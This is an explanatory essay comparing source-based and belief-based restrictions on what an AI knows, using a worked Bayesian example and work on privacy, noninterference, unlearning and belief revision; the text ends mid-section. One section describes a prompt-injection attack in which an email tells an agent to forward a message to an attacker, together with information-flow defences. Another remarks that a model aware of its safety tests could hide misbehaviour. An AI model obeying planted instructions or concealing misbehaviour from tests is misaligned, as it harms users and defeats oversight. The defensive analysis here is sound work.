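# Barring sources versus barring beliefs as ways to limit what an AI knows

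## What it means to keep an AI from knowing something

People who build AI systems sometimes want a system not to know something, such as the recipe for a nerve agent or the contents of a patient's medical file. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Epistemic exclusion* (2015) describes a hypothetical limit by that name, under which an AI would not model some particular part of physical or mathematical reality, or would model it only with a restricted class of models too crude for the best possible predictions. If the AI could inspect and rewrite its own workings, it would also have to continue not wanting to model the excluded part, a property Yudkowsky calls reflective stability. He illustrates the difficulty by asking how you would build an AI that predicts the rest of the world very well, but neither knows what you keep in your basement nor cares to find out.

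Most facts are linked to many other facts. Something in a basement may draw power, make noise and cost money, so knowing about it would help an AI forecast electricity demand or quarrels between neighbours. Yudkowsky guessed that with many naive solutions, the AI would build something that was not technically a model of the basement but served the same purpose in its predictions. When he wrote, nobody had studied how to build a reflectively stable exclusion. Researchers have since tried a more modest version on language models, leaving chosen material out of the training data or altering the model after training.

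The basement question also leaves open what the designer has to prevent. The rule could be that no picture from a camera in the basement may influence the AI, or that the AI may not come to believe there is a server in the basement, however it arrives at the idea. An AI can obey either rule while breaking the other. Stating the rules exactly requires some terms for belief and evidence.

### Credence, evidence and a server in the basement

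Belief comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls the strength of a belief a credence and writes it as a number, so someone who is 80% confident of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. On the Bayesian view, credences must behave like probabilities, so they are never negative, and the credences in a complete set of rival possibilities sum to 1. When new evidence arrives, the believer sets the credence of each possibility the evidence rules out to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. Philosophers call this procedure conditionalization, and they call the credence held before the evidence arrives the prior. A real AI system may not work this way, but describing an ideal reasoner that does makes it possible to say precisely what a rule forbids.

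Suppose an agent starts with a credence of 0.2 in S, the claim that there is a server in the basement. A camera there gives the right answer 95% of the time, whether or not S is true. A high electricity bill has probability 0.9 if S is true and 0.1 if it is false. A noise complaint from the neighbours next month has probability 0.8 if S is true and 0.05 if it is false. The three signals are independent given S, so once the agent knows whether there is a server, learning some of them doesn't change the probabilities of the others.

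It helps to picture 1,000 houses that match these figures exactly. In 200 of them there is a server and in 800 there is none, and they divide up by camera reading and bill like this:

| Camera reports | Bill | Houses with a server | Houses without | Credence in S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| server | high | 171 | 4 | 0.98 |
| server | low | 19 | 36 | 0.35 |
| no server | high | 9 | 76 | 0.11 |
| no server | low | 1 | 684 | 0.001 |

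Suppose the camera reports a server and the bill is high. Conditionalizing on both leaves only the top row of the table, which has 175 houses, 171 of them with a server. The agent's credence in S therefore rises from 0.2 to 171/175, or about 0.98.

The same calculation is quicker in odds. The agent starts with odds of 1 to 4 on S. Each signal multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal if S is true divided by its probability if S is false. That ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19 for the camera and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the bill, so the final odds are 1/4 × 19 × 9 = 42.75 to 1, which is again a credence of 0.98. The camera alone would have raised the agent's credence to 0.83, and the bill alone to 0.69.

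The new belief then changes the agent's other beliefs. Before any signal comes in, the agent gives a noise complaint a probability of 0.20. When the camera is positive and the bill is high, it raises that probability to 0.78. This illustrates Yudkowsky's point about linked facts, since an agent meant to forecast complaints well without having an opinion about the server would need another way to reach 0.78.

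### The two rules

A *source restriction* bars an agent from learning from certain inputs, whatever those inputs contain. If two histories (full records of what has reached the agent) differ only in the barred input, the agent must end up with the same beliefs in both. In symbols, let r be all the input the agent may use, let b and b′ be any two values of the barred input, and let C(X; b, r) be the agent's credence in a claim X after the history made up of b and r. A source restriction requires that C(X; b, r) = C(X; b′, r) for every X.

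Suppose the designer bars the camera and the bill is high. The agent must then have the same credence in S whether the camera reported a server or an empty room. The unrestricted agent violates this requirement by a wide margin, since its credence is 0.98 in one case and 0.11 in the other. The requirement covers every claim, so the agent's forecast of noise complaints must not depend on the camera's report either.

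A *content restriction* bars an agent from holding a certain belief, whatever evidence leads to it. The designer names a claim and a range, and the agent's credence in the claim must stay inside that range in every history. If the range for S is 0.1 to 0.3, the unrestricted agent stays inside it in only one of the table's four rows, where the camera reports no server and the bill is high. In one of the other rows, its credence is 0.001. An agent that is almost certain the basement has no server knows something about the basement, so a designer who wants the agent to be ignorant needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. In the strictest case, the range is the single value 0.2, and the agent keeps its prior whatever it sees.

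An agent can follow either rule while breaking the other. If the camera is barred, a high bill can still raise the agent's credence in S to 0.69, far outside the permitted range. An agent could also learn from the camera without leaving that range, if its credence only varied between 0.15 and 0.25.

Yudkowsky's definition is closer to a content restriction, since it concerns what the AI models rather than where its data came from. The fit is loose because he wants to rule out the modelling itself, whereas keeping the AI's credence in S within a set range would still permit the stand-in he worries about, as long as the stand-in did not count as a belief in S.

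The two rules differ most in the mathematical half of Yudkowsky's definition. He asks whether one could build an excellent mathematician with no knowledge of, and no interest in, whether 333 is prime. A source restriction can't prevent this knowledge, because a mathematician can settle the question without observing anything. The digits of 333 add up to 9, so casting out nines, an old method that finds a number's remainder on division by nine from the sum of its digits, immediately shows that 9 divides it. Would the AI have to ignore that method whenever it met 333 in decimal form? And what would it do if asked to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1)? A content restriction also fails for an ideal Bayesian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a proposition as the set of possibilities in which it is true. "333 is not prime" is true in all of them, so any agent whose credences obey the probability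 rules must give it a credence of 1.

Research on database privacy has formalized the same distinction. Differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics, requires the published result to be almost as likely with any one person's record in the database as with a default value in its place. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008), building on an interpretation by Cynthia Dwork and Frank McSherry, restates this as a guarantee about beliefs. Whatever else an observer knows, they will draw nearly the same conclusions whether or not the database includes that person's record. This is a source restriction on a single record, relaxed by a small allowance, ε. The paper proves that an allowance of ε in the statistical definition implies an allowance of at most e^ε − 1 in the belief version, so 0.1 becomes at most about 0.105.

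An observer can learn about you from a study even if your data was left out of it. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) gives the example of a study that finds evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. An observer who knows that you smoke will then think it more likely that you are at risk, even if you never took part. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) gives a more uncomfortable example, a model that infers people's sexual orientation from photographs. The model also works on people who stayed out of the study, so declining to take part does little to protect anyone. Guaranteeing what an observer will come to believe about you requires strong assumptions, such as that people's records are independent of each other, or that the observer already has every record except yours.

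*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) makes a similar distinction in machine learning. It uses "untraining" to mean reversing the effect of specific training examples, and "unlearning" to mean removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent.

### Trade secrets and nuclear secrets

American law contains a rough counterpart to each rule. It protects a trade secret, such as a manufacturing process, only against certain ways of acquiring it. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) for trade-secret cases list theft, bribery and espionage among the "improper means" and exclude "reverse engineering, independent derivation, or any other lawful means of acquisition". The Supreme Court had already written in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp* (1974) that trade-secret law does not protect against discovery by fair and honest means, including independent invention.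 A chemist who works out a rival's formula at her own bench may therefore use it, but one who got the same formula by bribing an employee may not.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, by contrast, defines nuclear secrets by subject, as did the 1946 Act it replaced. Its category of Restricted Data covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has released from the category. Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information* explains that such data is called "born classified" because it belongs to the category from the moment it originates, before any official has looked at it and whether or not the government owns it. Someone without a security clearance could even originate Restricted Data and have no right to possess it. The Code of Federal Regulations,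 in *What is the purpose of this part?*, defines information as "facts, data, or knowledge, as opposed to the medium in which it is contained".

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *How is information initially determined to be RD?*, as it stood in August 2026, the Department of Energy may classify information that private parties generated on their own, but only the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary can make that decision, and only in writing. The popular summary, that Restricted Data is secret whatever its origin, therefore needs some qualifying. Quist dates the first use of this power to June 2001, for a laser process that separates isotopes. He also notes that the Act forbids passing Restricted Data to people without authorisation, but doesn't forbid generating it. The statute thus restricts what people say more than what they believe, and an AI under a content restriction would be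 subject to a tighter rule than a physicist is.

Enforcement has also been awkward. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, which its author had written from public sources. The government dropped the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere.

### Why anyone would want an ignorant AI

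The most familiar reason to keep an AI from knowing something is that the knowledge is hazardous. A developer who fears that a model will help somebody make a pathogen cares what the model can explain, and hardly cares which document it learned from. The developer therefore needs a content restriction, which is hard to achieve by deleting documents. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer can remove a particular paper on designing novel viruses from the training data before training a new model. But how to synthesize a toxic molecule is a pattern that a model may learn from many documents, with no single item to remove.

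Privacy can call for either kind of restriction. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take this to cover models trained on the data, though Bogen and colleagues stress that this reading is disputed. They add that an erasure request might have nothing to do with what the model outputs. A person who wants a company to stop using her records is asking for a source restriction. If she instead wants no model to be able to tell that she is ill, she is asking for a content restriction, which erasing her records may not achieve, as the smoking study shows.

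Test material is the clearest case for restricting sources. If exam questions and their answers leak into the training data, a high score may only measure memory. The examiner wants the model to reach the right answers without having seen them, so a content restriction on the answers would defeat the purpose of the exam. Descriptions of safety tests may also be worth keeping out of the training data, because a model that knows how its overseers look for misbehaviour may be better able to hide it.

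A more speculative reason to limit what an AI knows is that detailed models of people could be dangerous. Arbital, a wiki with articles on AI alignment, describes a "behaviorist genie", an AI that carries out tasks and understands material objects and technology but models minds only in some approved, limited way. A sufficiently detailed model of a human might itself be sapient, and the AI might then wrong it, which Arbital calls mindcrime. An AI with a good model of its programmers could also manipulate them. The page proposes to exclude distant alien superintelligences as well. This should cause fewer complications, according to the page, because no aliens are visible and leaving them out should not disturb the rest of the AI's picture of the world. Humans are much more like the basement, since to avoid modelling them the AI would have to reliably recognize when it was modelling a human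 or anything that humans partly affect.

The page itself describes this as a very severe restriction that would block several obvious ways of teaching an AI what people value. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented there that the idea could wait until more urgent questions had run out, because he thought it was unlikely to matter.

How strict an exclusion has to be depends on the reason for it. Yudkowsky ends his page by suggesting that for most practical purposes some level of exclusion would be good enough, and that it might fall well short of perfect prediction of everything else combined with total ignorance of the excluded part. A householder who only objects to having a camera in the house may be satisfied once the camera has no effect on the AI, even if a high electricity bill still raises the AI's probability that there is a server to 0.69. That would not be enough for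 a householder who is hiding the server from thieves.

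## How barring a source works

An ideal agent obeys a source restriction by conditionalizing only on the permitted evidence. Suppose the camera is off limits and the bill is high. The agent can't tell whether the camera reported a server or an empty basement, so it adds the houses from both high-bill rows in the table. That gives 171 + 9 = 180 houses with a server and 4 + 76 = 80 without, so its odds on S are 2.25 to 1 and its credence is 0.69, the same as it would be from the bill alone. It then expects a noise complaint with probability 0.57, compared with 0.78 for an unrestricted agent that also had a positive camera report.

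Ignoring the camera is different from treating its missing report as a report of an empty basement. If the agent did the latter, its credence would be 0.11, which would be a mistake because nobody has told it that the basement is empty.

Barring the camera also hides things that the designer never wanted to hide, such as water on the basement floor. If one basement in a hundred floods in a given month, and none of the permitted evidence bears on whether this one has, the agent's credence in a flood stays at 0.01 even when the basement is flooding. The designer wanted an agent that didn't know about the server, but this agent thinks there probably is a server and doesn't know about the flood. A separate water alarm, computed from the camera's pictures, would alert the agent to the flood, but the designer would have to decide whether the bar on the camera also covered the alarm's signal, since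 the signal depends on the camera.

### Noninterference and the neighbour

Goguen and Meseguer (1982) arrived at nearly the same rule for computer security in *Security Policies and Security Models*. They call one group of users "noninterfering" with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. They model a system as a machine whose users change its state by issuing commands. Let w be a sequence of commands, let [w]ᵤ be what user u sees after it, and let P(w) be the same sequence with all of the first group's commands deleted. The first group doesn't interfere with u if [w]ᵤ = [P(w)]ᵤ for every possible w.

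In the basement example, the camera is a user, its reports are that user's commands, and the agent's credences are what u sees. Deleting the reports from the record must not change the credences. If two histories differ only in what the camera reported, deleting the reports makes them identical, so the agent must have the same credences in both, as a source restriction requires.

Nobody can test every possible history one by one. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, sets out a theorem, first proved by Goguen and Meseguer, that reduces the problem to single steps. The designer first says which states of the system count as alike from the agent's point of view, and then has to show three things:

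- Alike states produce the same outputs for the agent.
- Any given input takes alike states to alike states.
- A camera report on its own always leaves the system in a state that is alike to the one before.

Induction on the length of the history then shows that the camera doesn't interfere. Rushby applies the theorem to systems that control which storage locations each program may read and change.

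Goguen and Meseguer explicitly exclude security breaches in which someone infers unauthorized information from authorized information. So an agent that infers from the bill that there is probably a server does not violate noninterference. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean distinguishes information flow, in which causes matter, from mere information sharing. The bill and the camera share information because both depend on the server, and neither has to affect the other.

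The neighbour is a harder case. Suppose she has seen the footage and tells the agent that the camera reported a server. If the bill is high, the agent's credence goes back up to 0.98, as if it had watched the footage. In Goguen and Meseguer's model, her remark is a command from another user. Deleting the camera's reports leaves the remark in the sequence, so the agent may believe her without breaking the rule. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledge that users may get information outside the system, but they don't try to describe how.

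If the neighbour is replaced by a program inside the system that monitors the footage and forwards what it detects, an agent that listens to the program does violate noninterference, because the program would have nothing to forward without the camera's reports. Rushby shows that the plain definition forbids all influence through such intermediaries, which is sometimes more than the designer wants. His example is a device that encrypts messages before they go out on a network. The messages must cross the device, but only through the encryption unit or, for the address headers, through a bypass. The version of noninterference that suits this device, which Rushby credits to Haigh and Young, deletes a source's actions only if no approved intermediary acts after them.

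A designer who bars a source has to say whether the agent may still learn its contents secondhand. An examiner who keeps a leaked exam out of the training data would probably want to bar secondhand accounts too, because a forum post that repeats the questions does as much damage as the exam paper.

### Recording what a belief rests on

To obey the strict version, an agent needs to know where its beliefs came from. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a truth maintenance system (TMS), a program that records this. A separate problem solver draws the conclusions and passes each step to the program as a "justification", which consists of some premises and what follows from them. Every belief has a label that lists the sets of assumptions, called environments, from which the belief follows. The program leaves out any environment that leads to a contradiction, and any that contains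 a smaller one already on the list.

Suppose the agent starts with four assumptions: the camera's report is right (*camera*), the bill is genuine (*bill*), only a server could use so much power (*theory*), and servers have noisy fans (*fans*). The problem solver first concludes from the camera that there is a server, so S gets the label {camera}. It then reaches the same conclusion from the bill and the theory, and the program adds {bill, theory} to the label. An argument from the camera and the bill together would add nothing, because {camera} is already enough. Next, the solver concludes from S and *fans* that the neighbours will complain. That belief gets two environments, {camera, fans} and {bill, theory, fans}. Finally, the footage shows water, and the belief in a flood gets the label {camera}.

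| Belief | Label | Label after barring the camera |
|---|---|---|
| There is a server (S) | {camera}, {bill, theory} | {bill, theory} |
| The neighbours will complain | {camera, fans}, {bill, theory, fans} | {bill, theory, fans} |
| The basement has flooded | {camera} | none |

Barring the camera means deleting every environment that contains *camera*. The agent keeps its beliefs about the server and the complaints but no longer believes in the flood. It doesn't repeat any reasoning, because a belief survives if at least one of its environments is a subset of the permitted assumptions. De Kleer contrasts this with earlier systems, which marked each belief only as believed or not and had to do much more work when an assumption changed.

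The labels can also show a less obvious dependence. The agent may have learned the theory about power use from an archive of footage from other people's basements. The theory is then a conclusion with the label {archive}, and the second environment for S becomes {bill, archive}. If the bar covers all basement footage, it removes both environments, so the agent no longer believes there is a server, even though it may still read the bill.

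Beliefs in de Kleer's system are all-or-nothing. An agent with credences could do something similar by recording the factor by which each source multiplied its odds. To bar the camera, it would divide its odds of 42.75 to 1 by the camera's factor of 19, which gives 2.25 to 1. This works because the signals are independent given S and because the agent kept the factors. An agent that had stored only its final credence of 0.98 could not tell which factor to divide out. De Kleer and Williams (1987) added probabilities to assumption-based truth maintenance, in a system for finding faults in devices. But keeping full records can take a lot of computation, because n assumptions have up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a billion for 30 assumptions.

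### Removing a document from a trained model

Training a neural network on a document changes numerical weights that the network also uses for everything else, and later documents change the same weights again, so the network has no ledger like this. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) states the goal as a model that behaves as though the unwanted documents had never been in its training data. The standard of comparison is a model trained from scratch without them, which meets the goal by definition. But training a large language model from scratch is far too expensive to repeat for every deletion request.

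Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to retrain with less computation in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The developer splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers, for instance by voting. Each document is in only one shard, so it can have influenced only one model. To remove a document, the developer deletes it from its shard and retrains that model. If the developer saved copies of the model during training, retraining can start from a copy made before the document was introduced, which reduces the computation further. The shard number serves as a coarse version of de Kleer's label, since it identifies which part of the system a document could have affected.

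With 20 equal shards, removing one document takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. The saving shrinks as removal requests accumulate. If 30 documents scattered at random have to be removed, the developer has to retrain the models for about 16 of the 20 shards on average. Splitting the data also means that no single model learns from all of it.

Rezaei and colleagues consider even exact methods of this kind too expensive for large language models, and many researchers have turned to approximate untraining. Rezaei and colleagues take a saved copy of the model from before it was trained on the documents, train the copy on them, and subtract the resulting change in its weights from the finished model. This resembles dividing the odds by 19, except that the developer has to estimate the factor.

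### Labels for agents that read email

Language models also take in information after training, from the text that users or other programs give them. Developers now use these models to build AI agents that read documents and call "tools", such as a program that sends email. Outsiders can plant instructions in the text an agent reads, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize her recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the top message in her mailbox to an attacker.

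The Fides system attaches two labels to every piece of data. One records who may read it, and the other records whether it comes from a trusted source. Anything derived from several pieces gets labels that combine theirs. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both. If any of the original pieces is untrusted, the result is also untrusted. Before the agent takes a consequential action, such as sending an email, a separate program checks the labels and blocks the action if it would violate the policy.

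The integrity label works like a source restriction because it depends on where a text came from, not on whether it is true. A true statement in a stranger's email gets the same label as a false one. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of work on tracing evidence in AI agents, similarly concludes that unsafe behaviour can arise from influence and not just from content.

Once a simple agent with labels has read one untrusted email, its whole conversation becomes untrusted, and it can no longer send anything. Fides avoids this by storing the emails in variables that the main model can pass on without reading. If the user asks it to send her three latest emails to a colleague, the main model only has to name the variable and the recipient. If she wants a summary, a second model with no access to tools reads the emails and puts the summary in another variable. The main model can also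 have the second one return a yes-or-no answer, which limits the influence of the untrusted text to one bit.

With suitable policies, Fides stopped every prompt injection attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. With the policies enforced, it completed on average 8% more tasks than a basic agent with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 16% more with o1.

Fides provides a weaker guarantee than noninterference. It tracks the data that goes into each action, but not everything that can be inferred from the agent's choice of action, so an outsider who could see which tools the agent called might learn something about the secrets it had read. Costa and colleagues judge full noninterference too restrictive because, in effect, once the agent had used a tool that might read a secret, it could not use any tool that might write to a public place.

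Labels are also hard to track through the language model itself. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that when several labelled inputs go into a model, the only safe assumption at present is that the output depends on all of them. After a few steps every label covers everything, so the labels no longer distinguish one piece of data from another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing them with graded labels that show how much information an output carries about each input.

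Another approach, which Costa and colleagues describe but don't use in Fides, is to find out which messages influenced a response and then regenerate it from those messages alone. The second response doesn't depend on the messages left out, so it doesn't need their labels. The ideal agent obeys a source restriction in a similar way, by reasoning again as though the barred evidence had never arrived. But Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that estimating the influence of each input can take more computation than generating the response.

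### Copies, summaries and price lists

Somebody may save a still from the camera's footage, describe the footage in a letter, or use it to compile statistics. The designer then needs a test for which of these count as the camera. The test could be whether something is the same file as the footage, has similar content, or descends from the footage, meaning it would have been different if the footage had been different.

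| Item | Same file | Similar content | Descends from the footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the recording | yes | yes | yes |
| The neighbour's letter about what she saw | no | partly | yes |
| An insurer's price list, based partly on the footage | no | no | yes |
| A visitor's own photograph of the basement | no | yes | no |

Comparing files would bar only the copy. Comparing content would also bar the visitor's photograph, which does not derive from the camera's footage, but not the insurer's price list. Only the test of descent fits the idea that the camera should have no influence, direct or indirect. Read strictly, though, that test bars the whole price list even if the footage changed just one price by a few cents.

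Descent is also hard to establish after the fact. Two texts may agree because one was based on the other, or because they both describe the same thing. The tests in *Ghost in the Agent*, a 2026 paper on tracking influence through language-model agents, include control cases with overlapping topics and with facts the model already knew. A system such as Fides automatically gives a summary the labels of the emails it summarizes, but those labels are lost if an employee retypes the summary in a document outside the system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that digital signatures could help, for example by showing that documentation comes from the people who maintain the software. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that labels that are both appropriate and fully trustworthy can be hard to get.

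The same problem affects training data. Deleting a document from one shard achieves little if a blog post in another shard quotes it at length. Synthetic data, which developers produce with one language model to train another, adds a further step between the source and the new model. Siddiqui and colleagues note that its production usually starts from examples based on real sources. If one of those sources was barred, some of its influence may reach the new model through text that nobody would recognize as a copy.

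### Filters that choose by topic

A developer worried about a hazardous topic, such as nerve agents, is likely to remove documents about it from the training data using a classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories. Much of the filtering that developers do is a hybrid of this kind, meant to limit what the model knows but enforced on the documents it trains on. Once training starts, nothing stops the model from inferring the forbidden information from the documents that remain.

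Such a filter can fail in ways that a list of barred documents would not. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that removing a capability by filtering requires finding nearly all the data that produces it. But identifying that data is still an open research problem, and a model may also derive harmful information from data that looks harmless. In the basement example, a filter that removed every document mentioning a server would catch the neighbour's letter but let through an ordinary electricity bill, and an agent that read the bill would still have a credence of 0.69. The filter might also remove a plumber's report that the server was standing in ten centimetres of water, so the agent would not learn about the flood.

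A topic filter doesn't quite meet the definition of a source restriction either, because whether the agent can read a document depends on the document's content. Suppose the filter blocks only those camera reports that mention a server. An agent that knows this and expects a report every morning can infer from a missing report that it mentioned a server. If the bill is high, the agent's credence in S then rises to 0.98, as if it had read the report. To prevent this, the designer would have to block the camera's reports every morning, including those that show an empty basement.

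## How barring a belief works

Even if the designer blocks the camera every morning, the agent can read the electricity bill and conclude that there is probably a server. A designer who can't accept that conclusion, whatever it rests on, needs a content restriction. But what does it mean for an agent not to believe S? The designer might want any of these:

- The agent considers S but keeps its credence at the prior of 0.2, whatever evidence arrives.
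- The agent has no representation of S, so it has no credence in it at all.
- The agent believes S but acts as if it didn't know.

A content restriction is defined as a permitted range of credences, so it fits the agent with the fixed credence. People who ask for a model that "doesn't know" something may mean one of the other two agents, and all three behave quite differently in the basement example.

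### Fixing the credence at 0.2

Suppose the agent may use every input, the camera reports a server and the bill is high. Its credence in S would normally rise to 0.98, but the rule keeps it at 0.2. The neighbours complain with probability 0.8 if there is a server and 0.05 if there isn't, so an agent with credence c in S should forecast a complaint with probability

f = 0.8c + 0.05(1 − c) = 0.05 + 0.75c.

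With c = 0.2, the forecast is 0.20, the same as before any evidence came in. But of the 175 houses where the camera reports a server and the bill is high, the neighbours will complain about 137, or 78%.

The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, with a complaint counting as 1 and no complaint as 0. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 0.5 every time gives a score of 0.25. On those 175 houses, the restricted agent scores 0.51 and an unrestricted one scores 0.17. Across all 1,000 houses, the scores are 0.16 and 0.08, so the rule roughly doubles the error. Allowing a credence of up to 0.3 hardly helps, because the forecast still can't exceed 0.275.

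The agent could instead keep its credence in S at 0.2 and still forecast a complaint with probability 0.78. But then anyone who knows how often the two kinds of house draw complaints can recover the barred credence from the forecast. Solving the formula for c gives c = (f − 0.05)/0.75, and the forecast, which is 0.783 before rounding, yields (0.783 − 0.05)/0.75 ≈ 0.98. The agent can do the same calculation and could then use the result to predict anything else that depends on the server, such as how warm the floor above it gets. Yudkowsky worried about something that was not technically a model of the basement but functioned as one. Here the complaint forecast alone can function that way, even though the agent classes it as a belief about complaints.

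An agent like this also breaks the rules of probability unless it changes another belief. If it still thinks that houses with a server draw complaints 80% of the time, it has to put the chance of complaints about this house without a server at about 78% instead of 5%. It must therefore believe that the basement probably contains something else noisy. An agent that was nearly certain the basement held a humming metal cabinet that used a lot of power, but only 20% confident that the cabinet was a server, would fully comply with the rule barring the belief.

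Fixing the credence also distorts what the agent thinks of its evidence. The agent knows that the camera reported a server. If it is 80% confident that there is no server, it must be 80% confident that the camera is wrong, although the camera is wrong in only 4 of the 175 houses. An agent that judged its instruments by experience would gradually learn to distrust a reliable camera.

The rule has one clear advantage over barring the camera. If the footage shows water on the floor, the agent is allowed to believe there is a flood, because the rule bars only S. The agent with no camera missed the flood, but it could raise its forecast of complaints when the bill was high. Which agent is more useful depends on whether its owner cares more about detecting floods or predicting the neighbours' complaints.

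### Giving up a belief takes others with it

Logicians have studied a version of this problem in which an agent either believes something or doesn't. The dominant theory, called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, dates from 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes it, the theory represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything the set implies. To "contract" the set by a sentence is to remove that sentence. The remaining sentences must all come from the original set and must not imply the removed one, and the agent should lose no more beliefs than it has to. Logical truths are an exception. They follow from any set of beliefs, so they cannot be removed. A content restriction on whether 333 is prime runs into a similar obstacle.

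Deleting the sentence "there is a server" doesn't help if the agent can derive it again. The truth maintenance program from the previous section recorded two ways of deriving S, one from *camera* (the camera's report is right) and one from *bill* and *theory* together (the bill is genuine, and only a server could use so much power). To stop believing S, the agent must give up *camera* and also either *bill* or *theory*. Either choice is logically acceptable. Giving up *bill* means thinking the bill may be a mistake, and giving up *theory* means thinking something else might use that much power. Either way, the agent also stops believing there is a flood, since that belief rested only on *camera*. It could have kept that belief if the program had recorded the camera's reliability about servers and its reliability about water as separate assumptions.

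In AGM's terms, the remainders are the largest sets of assumptions that don't imply S. Here they are {*bill*, *fans*} and {*theory*, *fans*}, where *fans* is the assumption that servers have noisy fans. A "selection function" picks the best remainders, and the agent keeps the assumptions they have in common. The agent therefore keeps *fans* and either *bill* or *theory* if the function picks one remainder, but only *fans* if it picks both.

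Somebody has to supply the selection function. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, or how useful they are for inquiry, and giving up the least entrenched first. Laws of nature should generally outrank single facts, so the agent would keep its theory of power use and stop trusting its electricity bill, which the designer may not have intended. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, point out that the theory requires such preferences but offers limited guidance on how to get them from users, data or experts. The same problem arises in logics that describe how things change over time. *Constructive Preference Relations* (2026) likewise bases the choice on which beliefs the agent finds more plausible.

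An order to stop believing something can affect two agents differently even when they hold the same beliefs, because their reasons for those beliefs may differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example about new information. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob inferred Smith's vote from her party's support because he believes she will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party is against the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob expects her not to.

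Language models raise the same difficulty. In *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) ask whether a model whose developer wants it to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. If the model keeps that statement and also knows that the tower is in Paris, it can infer the forgotten fact.

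AGM can also bring back a barred belief, which should worry anyone trying to keep a secret. Under Recovery, its most disputed principle, an agent that gives up a belief and later regains it also regains every other belief it lost in giving up the first. Suppose you believe that George is a criminal and that he is a mass murderer. If you give up the belief that he is a criminal, you must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. Then you learn that he is a shoplifter. A shoplifter is a criminal, so by Recovery you must again believe that George is a mass murderer.

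This happens because the contraction kept the sentence "if George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer", which doesn't imply that he is a criminal and so did not need to be removed. Philosophers treat the result as a flaw in a theory of reasonable belief. For a designer who wants an ignorant agent, it means that a method that removes as little as possible may leave conditional statements that let the agent infer the secret again from a harmless hint. Versions of the theory that operate only on an agent's basic beliefs, and drop whatever it had merely derived from them, do not satisfy Recovery.

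### Removing the concept

An agent with no representation of S is a different case. *Variable Forgetting in Reasoning about Knowledge* (2014) describes two kinds of forgetting that roughly match the first two items on the designer's list. In Baral and Zhang's work, an agent that forgets a claim does not know whether it is true. In the other approach, the agent keeps the strongest conclusion that does not depend on the forgotten term.

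The method for barring a belief goes back to George Boole in 1854, and *Compositional Belief Update* (2014) gives its usual form. The method takes two copies of what the agent knows, replaces the barred claim with "true" in one and "false" in the other, and joins the copies with "or". Suppose the agent knows that there is a server and that, if there is one, the neighbours will complain, and the barred claim is "there is a server". Replacing that claim with "true" leaves only the claim that the neighbours will complain. Replacing it with "false" produces a contradiction, which drops out. The agent therefore still believes that the neighbours will complain, but can no longer say why.

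Becker, Kern-Isberner and colleagues (2021), in *Forgetting Formulas and Signature Elements in Epistemic States*, illustrate a general version of this operation with an agent observing an animal. The agent knows that penguins are birds, that anything that flies is a bird and not a penguin, and that anything that can't fly is either a penguin or not a bird. The animal must therefore be a penguin, a flying bird, or something that is neither a bird nor able to fly. After the agent forgets the term "penguin", it has only trivial beliefs about penguins. But it still distinguishes birds that can't fly from the other two cases, and in this example those birds are exactly the penguins, so it keeps the category without the word for it.

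Becker and colleagues also tried to apply the same principles to forgetting a whole sentence, as in contraction, and got only trivial operations. They think this supports the view that the two kinds of change are essentially different.

For an agent with credences, removing a concept means adding up the probabilities over the cases where S is true and the cases where it is false. Probability theorists call this marginalization. Applied to the 1,000 houses, it leaves the agent with a table that links camera reports and bills directly to complaints and doesn't mention servers:

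| Camera reports | Bill | Forecast with the credence fixed at 0.2 | Forecast with the concept removed | Credence in S that can be computed from the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| server | high | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| server | low | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| no server | high | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| no server | low | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

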